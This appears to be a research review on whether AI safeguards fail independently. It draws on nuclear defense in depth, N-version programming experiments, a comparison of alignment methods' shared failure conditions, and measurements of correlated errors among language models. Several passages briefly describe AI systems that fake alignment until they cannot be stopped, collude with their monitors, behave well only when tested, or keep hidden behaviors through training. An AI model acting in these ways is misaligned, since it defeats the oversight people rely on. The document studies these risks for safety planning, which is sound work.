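# Independence between safeguards in plans for the transition to advanced AI

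## What does it mean for safeguards to fail independently?

Many researchers and companies expect AI systems to become far more capable than today's, and some fear that such systems could cause catastrophic harm. A person might use one to make a biological weapon, or a system might pursue aims its makers never intended. A *transition plan* is a published account of how to reach far more capable AI without a catastrophe. In a short plan, for example, the company that builds a model would train it to refuse requests for help with weapons, a separate program (a classifier) would screen users' requests and the model's answers, and a government institute would test every new model and could block its release.

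Each of these measures is a *safeguard*, a technical, legal or social measure meant to prevent or limit catastrophic harm from AI. Plans contain several because nobody has found one that is reliable enough on its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a shift in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. This research often looked for a single, extremely dependable solution, but the paper suggests that combining several imperfect ones is now the more prominent idea. It cites Google DeepMind, which appeals to this idea in its work against misuse, and OpenAI, which lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety. How much the combination helps depends on whether the safeguards would fail on the same occasions.

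### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

*Defense in depth* means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The phrase was originally military. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history page on *defense in depth*, the French and German armies in the First World War built deep systems of trenches and strong points so that an enemy could not break through the front. The NRC now applies the phrase to protecting the public from radiation. Its glossary entry defines *defense in depth* as using independent and redundant layers, so that a plant never relies on one layer alone, however robust.

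The International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards for nuclear installations, defines defense in depth more strictly. In its glossary, IAEA (2022), it requires the levels to be independently effective. By that standard, barriers that a single fault can disable together do not properly qualify as defense in depth.

The agency distinguishes five levels, and each has a rough counterpart in AI. The first prevents departures from normal operation, as refusal training does. The second detects and controls them, as monitoring software does. At the third level, safety systems prevent serious damage and return the plant to a safe state, much as an operator might shut down a misbehaving model. The fourth limits a severe accident, as cutting off the computers running a stolen model would. The fifth reduces the consequences, as a vaccine stockpile would if someone used AI to design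 a pathogen.

This reasoning applies only if each safeguard could prevent the harm by itself. Suppose an evaluator, a body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports to a regulator that acts only on those reports. The two organizations together form one safeguard. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the other, the pair fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), because either failure is enough to allow the harm. Counting the safeguards in a plan therefore requires first working out which measures could prevent the harm alone.

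The best-known picture of defense in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, each hole is a condition in which that protection fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts explaining accidents by the mistakes of the person on the spot with explaining them by the system around that person. The model takes the system view. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces the model's development over ten years, which Reason's collaborator John Wreathall directly influenced, and discusses its critics.

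In the plan with refusal training, a classifier and a government test, refusal training might fail on requests in a rare language. If the classifier's makers also trained it mostly on English, and the institute tests only in English, then all three safeguards share the same gap. People who use the Swiss cheese picture tend to suggest adding more safeguards or shrinking the gaps in each one. A fourth English-only check would do little here. A check with different gaps would help, perhaps one from a team that tests in forty languages, even if it is mediocre in all of them.

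### Independence as a claim about probability

Two safeguards are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If A is the event that the first safeguard fails and B is the event that the second fails, independence means that P(B | A), the probability of B given A, equals P(B). The probability that both fail is then P(A) × P(B).

In the IAEA glossary, equipment fails when it can no longer function, whether or not anyone needs it at the time, and a backup's failure may stay hidden until a test or an emergency. Many AI safeguards are backups against harms that have not yet happened, so their failures could stay hidden for a long time.

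Safeguards can look nothing alike and still fail together. A classifier and a government test are very different things, but both may depend on the same list of dangerous topics, and a topic missing from the list gets past both. Deliberate difference between safeguards, or *diversity*, is meant to make their failures less correlated, and the IAEA definition of diversity promises only to reduce the possibility of shared failure. (John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that programmers who worked separately still produced programs that failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.)

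People also use "independent" for organizations. The agency's standards require a nuclear regulator to be functionally separate from bodies whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. This separation protects against pressure, which can make two checks fail together, but not against a shared mistake. For example, two institutes with separate budgets and no common staff will both pass a dangerous model if they rely on the same test and it misses the danger.

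Engineers have a stricter test for equipment. Under the IAEA definition, a device is independent if it works regardless of what other equipment does and also survives the effects of the event it is needed for. An AI company could easily break the second condition by running its intruder alarm on a network that the intruder could take over. Two identical valves in separate buildings can meet both conditions, but one manufacturing defect could still disable them both. The probabilistic definition is more demanding, and it is the sense of "independence" that matters for a transition plan.

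For two safeguards that each fail with probability p, a single number measures how far they are from independence. The correlation ρ is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when each safeguard fails exactly when the other does. The formula is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term, p², is the probability that both safeguards fail by coincidence. The second, ρp(1 − p), is the covariance of the two failures, which is their correlation ρ times the variance p(1 − p) of each. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0, both fail 1% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%. When the first safeguard fails, the second then also fails 37% of the time, instead of 10%.

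Correlation can also be negative, meaning that one safeguard tends to hold when the other fails. At p = 0.1, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.11, at which the two safeguards never fail together. Independence is therefore a benchmark rather than the best possible result, though a planner who achieved it would have done well.

The difference between independent and perfectly correlated failures grows quickly with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, the developer would be better off with a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

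### Failures from a common cause

With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the probability that all of them fail, so reliability engineers often start from the causes. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. The examples in the IAEA glossary include design flaws, maintenance errors, natural events and one failure that cascades into others. The safeguards can fail in different ways. For example, a budget cut might leave a company's monitoring team with a backlog of alerts and also end the company's contract with an outside evaluator. When a shared cause makes safeguards fail in the same way, as when two classifiers pass the same disguised request, the IAEA calls this common mode failure, which is one type of common-cause failure.

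The *beta-factor model*, a standard tool in nuclear reliability work, splits each safeguard's failures in two. A share β comes from a common cause that disables every safeguard in the group at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to that safeguard. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p, this gives approximately

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If three safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.1 and are independent (β = 0), all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If one failure in ten instead comes from the common cause (β = 0.1), that cause makes all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and coincidence adds 0.09³, or about 0.07%. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the independent figure.

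Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind shrinks only the coincidence term and leaves the total at about 1.01%. Even a hundred more could not push it below 1%, because βp does not depend on n. Halving β while keeping three safeguards gives about 0.59%. Making all three twice as reliable, with β unchanged, gives a slightly lower total of 0.51%, so reliability matters as well as separation. Even a poor safeguard can help a lot if the common cause does not affect it. If a fourth safeguard fails half the time, but independently of the original three, adding it lowers their total to about 0.54%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a research technique whose failures are not highly correlated with those of the others often deserves priority over a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses.

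The model is crude because it treats the safeguards as interchangeable and assumes the common cause disables all of them or none, whereas a real cause may disable two of three. The result also depends heavily on which items the analyst puts in the group. In a report on that choice, NRC staff say the items in such groups are usually similar in features like mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. They warn that uncertainty in the modeling can lead to overestimates as well. If β is too high, a planner might add separation that was never needed.

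All the inputs above are illustrative. Nobody is known to have measured β for AI safeguards, and p is hardly better known. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment methods share ways of failing, but their analysis is theoretical, and they knew of no earlier work on the question. Nuclear engineers have more data, but it is still limited because common-cause failures are rare even in their field, as Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026) note in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. Countries exchange their records of such failures through the project. The model can still show AI planners the general pattern, which is that beyond a few safeguards, shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

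### When someone is looking for the shared weakness

Both formulas treat failure as random, which is more accurate for a worn pump than for a deliberate attack. Suppose three independent safeguards together let through one harmful request in a thousand. Someone who sends a thousand varied requests, each with that same small chance, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A skilled attacker will do better by studying the safeguards and choosing requests likely to beat all of them. Once a request works, the attacker can repeat it and share it with others, and the chance of success on the next try is close to 100%.

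How often safeguards fail together in ordinary use is a poor guide to security. Two classifiers might almost never miss the same request in a year of normal traffic and still share a weakness that ordinary users never trigger. Security against an attacker depends on whether such a weakness exists and how much work it takes to find. The IAEA glossary defines defense in depth separately for security, where the layers are things that an adversary has to "overcome or circumvent". Circumvention matters for AI too, because a thief who copies a model and runs it elsewhere bypasses the company's classifier.

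The adversary could also be the AI system itself. Dung and Mai's possible failure modes include AI systems that pretend to share human goals until people can no longer stop them, and AI systems that collude with the ones assigned to monitor them. In the second case, one safeguard's failure causes another's. Separation still helps against either kind of adversary, because a weakness shared by very different safeguards should be harder to find, but p² no longer measures how much.

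### Where a plan can separate its safeguards

A planner can separate safeguards along at least seven dimensions. For each, the table gives an example and a shared cause of failure that the separation would guard against.

| Dimension | Example of separation | Shared cause it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Two countries can each stop the release of a model | One government repeals its AI law |
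| Institution type | A court and a regulator can each order a halt | Political appointees take control of an agency |
| Funder | Different sources pay for two evaluators | One donor or company withdraws its money |
| Technical method | One check reads a model's answers, another its internal workings | A model behaves well whenever it detects a test |
| Personnel | Different people design and run each check | Colleagues share a mistaken belief |
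| Infrastructure | Monitoring runs on a different provider's computers | An outage or break-in at one provider |
| Timing of the decision | One safeguard acts on a condition fixed in advance, another on a judgment at the time | Panic or commercial pressure in a particular week |

Differences in technical method and personnel have direct counterparts in nuclear practice. The IAEA glossary lists different working principles, design teams, manufacturers and physical methods among the attributes that make systems diverse. Differences in jurisdiction, institution type and funder matter more for AI than in nuclear practice because so many AI safeguards are laws and organizations.

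Nuclear plants offer a partial precedent for using timing to make safeguards more independent. A plant's grace period is the time it stays safe with no action by its staff, typically between 20 minutes and 12 hours. During that time, safety does not depend on what a frightened operator decides. A *trigger* is a condition fixed in advance that requires a stated action once it is met. It could similarly allow a safeguard to take effect without waiting for a decision by a minister or chief executive.

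Safeguards that are separate in one respect aren't necessarily separate in others. Institutes in Britain and Japan could answer to different laws, have different budgets and employ different people, but still buy their tests from the same supplier. A planner can check for this by taking the safeguards two at a time, going down the table, and trying to name a single event that would disable both.

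## What did engineers learn from building separate versions of one system?

Software engineers have studied separation between people by experiment, since many people can write the same program and a researcher can run every version on the same inputs. Their technique is *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. N teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, the finished programs run side by side, and a vote decides which output the system uses. Running identical copies of one program on several computers would protect against a broken computer, but every copy would contain the same mistakes.

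A vote among three versions fails when at least two of them fail. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, this happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. Three programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would then form a system that fails about three times in a million runs. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that engineers might combine versions that had skipped formal testing to get more reliability for less money. By the mid-1980s Airbus was running two separate programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310. All of this assumed that the versions would fail independently, which no experiment had properly tested.

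### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the test that John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, ran to fill that gap. Nine of Knight's students and eighteen of Leveson's each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

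The students could consult any reference book but not each other. Each received fifteen worked examples. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a trusted 28th program. They estimated that this equaled about twenty years of real use.

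Individually, the 27 versions were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two versions failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343 and four on 242. Eight failed together on two inputs.

To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate from the results. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

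P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, which leaves 1 − P₀ − P₁ for two or more. By the calculation in Shape of Code's June 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, the expected number of joint failures over a million inputs is about 127. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

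The same pattern appears in individual pairs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, but would have done so only about twice if their failures had been independent.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Working at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same errors as other students.

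Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students largely agreed on which parts were most difficult. Or people may also make many unusual mistakes, but compilers and tests catch those and leave the common ones.

### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that this had been a casual class project rather than real N-version programming. They said it lacked a rigorous specification, strict rules for communication and adequate testing. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams worked in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

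Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had never tested independence. Counting identical faults misses cases where unrelated faults in different parts of two programs make both fail on the same input. They also pointed out that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so the six designs were nearly the same. Voting also encouraged similar designs, because UCLA's system compared intermediate results as well as final ones, and programs can only agree on intermediate results if they do the work in similar steps.

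The reply is convincing on independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly himself later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. But Knight and Leveson's conclusion was narrower than their critics suggested. They had shown that independence failed for one small program. They advised against relying on the technique for extreme reliability, but did not say it was useless.

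Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds a technical reason to think that their chosen problem was an unusually hard test of the technique. The program combines many conditions with the word "or". An error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version. Unrelated mistakes can therefore make different versions fail on the same inputs.

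### How much the extra versions helped

Even in the 1986 data, voting helped. The average three-version system failed on about 0.004% of inputs, against 0.07% for the average single program. However, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A buyer gets one system and cannot know in advance whether it is a good one.

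Estimates of how much reliability improved when versions of the NASA programs were combined vary widely. These programs process readings from motion sensors in an aircraft. Bishop reports that the average group of three failed only about four times less often than a single version. The figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a gain of about 30 times, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk report 80 to 330 times in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

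Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment on the same problem, with 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong. Thirty of the 34 programs passed all 100,000 final tests. Programs failed together on only 57 inputs, and the same badly written program was involved each time. From this they claimed that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one.

This claim looks too high. To get the average number of failures per group of three, they divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups. But each pair of programs belongs to 32 different groups, and the pair's joint failures would make the vote fail in all of them. Counting each joint failure 32 times gives an average of 0.3 failures per 100,000 runs rather than 0.0095. A single version averaged 139, so a group of three would fail about 460 times less often. That improvement is still large, and much larger than in the NASA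 project.

Part of the difference probably lies in the specification. NASA's teams worked from an early draft with mistakes in it, while the Hong Kong teams had a corrected version. Other experiments also suggest that the specification matters. Bishop reports that in a German study of a reactor shutdown program, 12 of the 104 initial faults came from the specification the programmers shared. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but left 10 of the 12 specification faults, which made up more than half of the 18 that remained.

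### Why separate teams still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures would exceed the independent rate even if the teams had nothing in common except the problem. They considered the population of programs that people might write for a task and defined the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of these programs that fail on it.

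Now pick two programs at random. For any particular x, knowing that one fails says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability that matters is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

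The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half the inputs have difficulty 0.02 and the other half 0.18. The mean is 0.10, so two versions that failed independently would fail together 1% of the time. The actual figure is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², which is 1.64%. The extra 0.64% is the variance of the difficulty. When one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 10% to 16.4%. The correlation between the two versions' failures is only about 0.07, but it raises joint failure by nearly two thirds.

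In this model, adding versions keeps lowering the chance that all of them fail, whereas in the beta-factor model the common cause sets a minimum for that chance. But each added version helps less than the one before. A third version fails on almost 18% of the inputs on which the first two both fail, because nearly all of those inputs are hard.

### Making the difficulties differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. On a given input x, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

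P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is neither tendency. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which both methods are the same, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

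With the same numbers as before but the difficulties reversed for method B, B fails only 2% of the time on inputs where A fails 18% of the time, and vice versa. Each method still fails on 10% of inputs overall. The probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, on every input, and the covariance is −0.64%. Joint failures are therefore rarer than the 1% expected under independence, even though neither method has become more reliable.

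There is some evidence that this can happen in practice. In a project with teams in England, Norway and Finland, researchers switched individual faults on and off in reactor protection programs and measured how often pairs of faults caused joint failures. Some pairs failed together far less often than chance would predict. Bishop traced this to faults that erred in opposite directions. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's could only produce a wrong 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong on the same input.

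However, using different methods helps only if it changes which inputs are hard, and many obvious differences between methods don't do this. Bishop found that the choice of programming language had little to do with how often programs shared faults. The covariance is also very hard to know in advance because, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, measuring the difficulty of even one input would take a large number of independently written programs. So a designer usually has to reason about which inputs are likely to be hard for each method.

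### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Airbus used separately developed software versions in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340. It treated them as extra reassurance and did not rely on them for certification. Boeing decided against separate versions for its 777, reasoning that keeping teams apart would also restrict the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one kind of processor. Boeing's choice was reasonable, given how many shared failures start in the specification.

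As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in a system with diverse versions. They considered this only weak evidence that diversity helped, because nobody knows how the same systems would have performed with one well-tested version.

Civil aircraft also have to meet a target of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is far too rare to check by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't show they have met such a target by multiplying the failure rates of two good versions. That calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could justify the assumption at such low rates.

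Nuclear protection systems often have a simpler structure, with two separate channels that can each shut the reactor down on its own. Danger therefore arises only if both fail, as in the formulas above. Engineers also make the channels differ in function. Bishop's examples of diverse protections include shutdown rods, water containing neutron-absorbing boron, and a concrete containment building. These work on different physical principles, so a design mistake in one is unlikely to affect the others.

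A method that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1994 divides diversity into six attributes: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Signal diversity means that the channels measure different things, such as pressure in one and temperature in the other. It may add more protection than a second team of programmers, because a situation that is ambiguous from the pressure readings could be obvious from the temperature.

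### Versions written by AI

N-version programming used to be expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

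On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs still failed on the same inputs when they were written in different languages or by different agents. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. These circles differ whenever the triangle formed by the points has an angle above 90 degrees.

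The researchers also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment and believed that none of their common faults came from it, but the ambiguity evidently misled readers for forty years.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence that the technique is useful. The gain is less impressive when one very poor program is set aside, because that program caused more than half of all the failures and the other 47 averaged only about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. Voting almost entirely removed the unusual mistakes but had no effect on the shared one. The experiment covers only one small problem, and the researchers list overlapping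 training data among the possible causes of the correlation.

### From programs to AI safeguards

The lesson about specifications applies to AI too. When several safeguards rely on the same list of dangerous topics, that list is their shared specification, and separate staff will not find what is missing from it. Programs in a vote must agree on the right answer, and correct versions could disagree if they were built from different specifications. AI safeguards have an advantage here because two safeguards that can each block a request don't need to agree. Their designers can start from different lists, though this causes more false halts (stops when there was no danger).

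AI safeguards can also find the same cases hard. A request that looks like ordinary vaccine research may be difficult for a refusal-trained model, a classifier and a human reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that giving the three to different organizations would leave much of the correlation between their failures in place. Littlewood and Miller's result suggests adding a check that doesn't depend on reading the request, such as customer screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, where cases are difficult for largely different reasons.

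The measurements are harder to transfer to AI safeguards. Developers can run a classifier on a million prompts, but they have no equivalent of the trusted 28th program for checking which requests were dangerous. Laws and institutions can't even be tested a million times. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a protection system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and no emergency power over AI will ever have such a record.

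The models also assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. In the worked example, an attacker who knows which inputs are hard would send only those, and two versions built by the same method would both fail 3.24% of the time instead of 1.64%. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the probability that both versions fail is 0.36% for every input, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. Deliberately different methods therefore help even more against an attacker than against random inputs, at least until the attacker finds an input that is hard for both.

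Finally, institutions react to each other, unlike the programs in these experiments. A regulator might examine a model less carefully because an evaluator has already approved it, or an evaluator might hesitate to fail a model that a respected regulator has passed. Both formulas assume that the two checks fail independently on any given case. That assumption no longer holds when one institution relies on another's verdict, and both can then miss cases that either would have caught alone.

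## Do technical AI safety methods share ways of failing?

Separately written programs fail together partly because their programmers work from the same specification. Many methods for making AI models safe also share a starting point, because they adjust the behavior of a language model that has already been trained to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*. If pretraining gives a model a dangerous tendency that the model can hide, several of these methods might miss it.

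Dung and Mai looked for such overlaps among seven methods. They judged whether each of seven conditions had a non-negligible chance of making each method fail.

### Seven methods and seven conditions

Three of the methods are cheap to add to companies' existing training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the raters with an AI that applies written rules. *Weak-to-strong generalization* trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's answers, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor.

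In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds the activity inside a model associated with a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens that activity. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

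In the table, a cross means the condition threatens the method, a dash means it does not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai found the case unclear.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | – | – | – | ? | – | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
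| Models start faking good behavior early in training | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | – | – |
| AI systems collude with each other | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ? | – |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave generally | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | – | – |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ |

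The top row refers to the *safety tax*, the extra expense, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. A method with a high safety tax can fail because developers don't use it. The row on narrow training refers to a finding that models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated areas.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five failure conditions. RLHF has no others, so adding the other two methods to it would not protect against any of its failure conditions. RLHF avoids collusion only because its feedback comes from people.

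Scientist AI and iterated amplification have far fewer crosses, but both carry a high safety tax. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than an ordinary model for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept this tax more readily than companies afraid of falling behind.

Debate and representation engineering mostly fail under different conditions. In theory, a debater can expose an opponent that is faking good behavior, which representation engineering might miss. Most of the conditions that threaten debate do not threaten representation engineering. The only condition that Dung and Mai count as a threat to both is behavior that does not carry over to new situations, which threatens six of the seven methods. They therefore recommend more research on combining the two,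 although they knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system.

### How far to trust the table

The paper's table is more favorable than its text in three cells. The text treats extreme or sudden capability growth as a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark. The AIs in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion according to the text, but the table has two dashes. The discussion also exempts representation engineering from the problem of behavior that doesn't carry over, contradicting both the table and the earlier text. The version Dung and Mai published in conference proceedings in July 2026 has the same discrepancies.

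If the text is right, iterated amplification has four crosses instead of two, and the case for it is considerably weaker. Scientist AI would also share one condition, instead of none, with each of RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate. The advice to combine debate with representation engineering still holds, because the two would still share only one condition.

A larger limitation is that the table records two researchers' judgment, not measurements. Dung and Mai acknowledge this by calling the analysis exploratory. The table also gives every condition the same weight. A method with one cross could be worse than a method with four if its one condition has a 50% chance of occurring and the other method's four conditions have a 5% chance each.

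Methods with crosses for different conditions can still fail together. For example, intense competition between companies could make them unwilling to pay for Scientist AI and also produce the sudden jumps in capability that threaten RLHF. Two methods that share a condition might also fail on different occasions when it occurs. The analysis leaves out monitoring, testing and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they differ so much from the seven methods.

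Some experiments support the worry about overlap. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that three standard training methods together could fail to remove a hidden behavior from a model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) discuss *unlearning*, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two function in similar ways.

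### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Many safeguards use one AI model to check another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that the companies training the most capable models increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. Using a checker from a different company seems an easy way to make it more independent of the model it checks. Researchers can test how much this helps by giving many models the same questions.

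*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

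Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two inaccurate ones from the same company.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of the gap is legitimate because some applicants are a poor fit, but the simulation shows how little protection twenty similar checks can add.

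Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 for models that always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

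Goel and colleagues used this measure to test nine models as judges of 39 others. The judges graded answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the solutions, and they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and score remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

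Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They caution that this is only a correlation. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but both studies used the HuggingFace leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent.

### Newer measurements

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers all fail on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but excludes both predictions. However, some of the 17 may not be real failures, because a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

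Chen also compared 15 models from nine companies. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different companies than between models from the same company. The average correlation was 0.46 for different companies and 0.53 for the same company on a mixed set of questions, and 0.38 and 0.40 on a harder set.

Chen found that the multiple-choice format had hidden cases where every model failed, probably because at least one of many models is likely to guess right. When the models had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions, all of them failed on 12.7%. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues relied mainly on multiple choice, so their data may understate how often large groups of models fail together. However, a panel of five AI models graded the written answers, so the 12.7% figure could itself contain shared errors.

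*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

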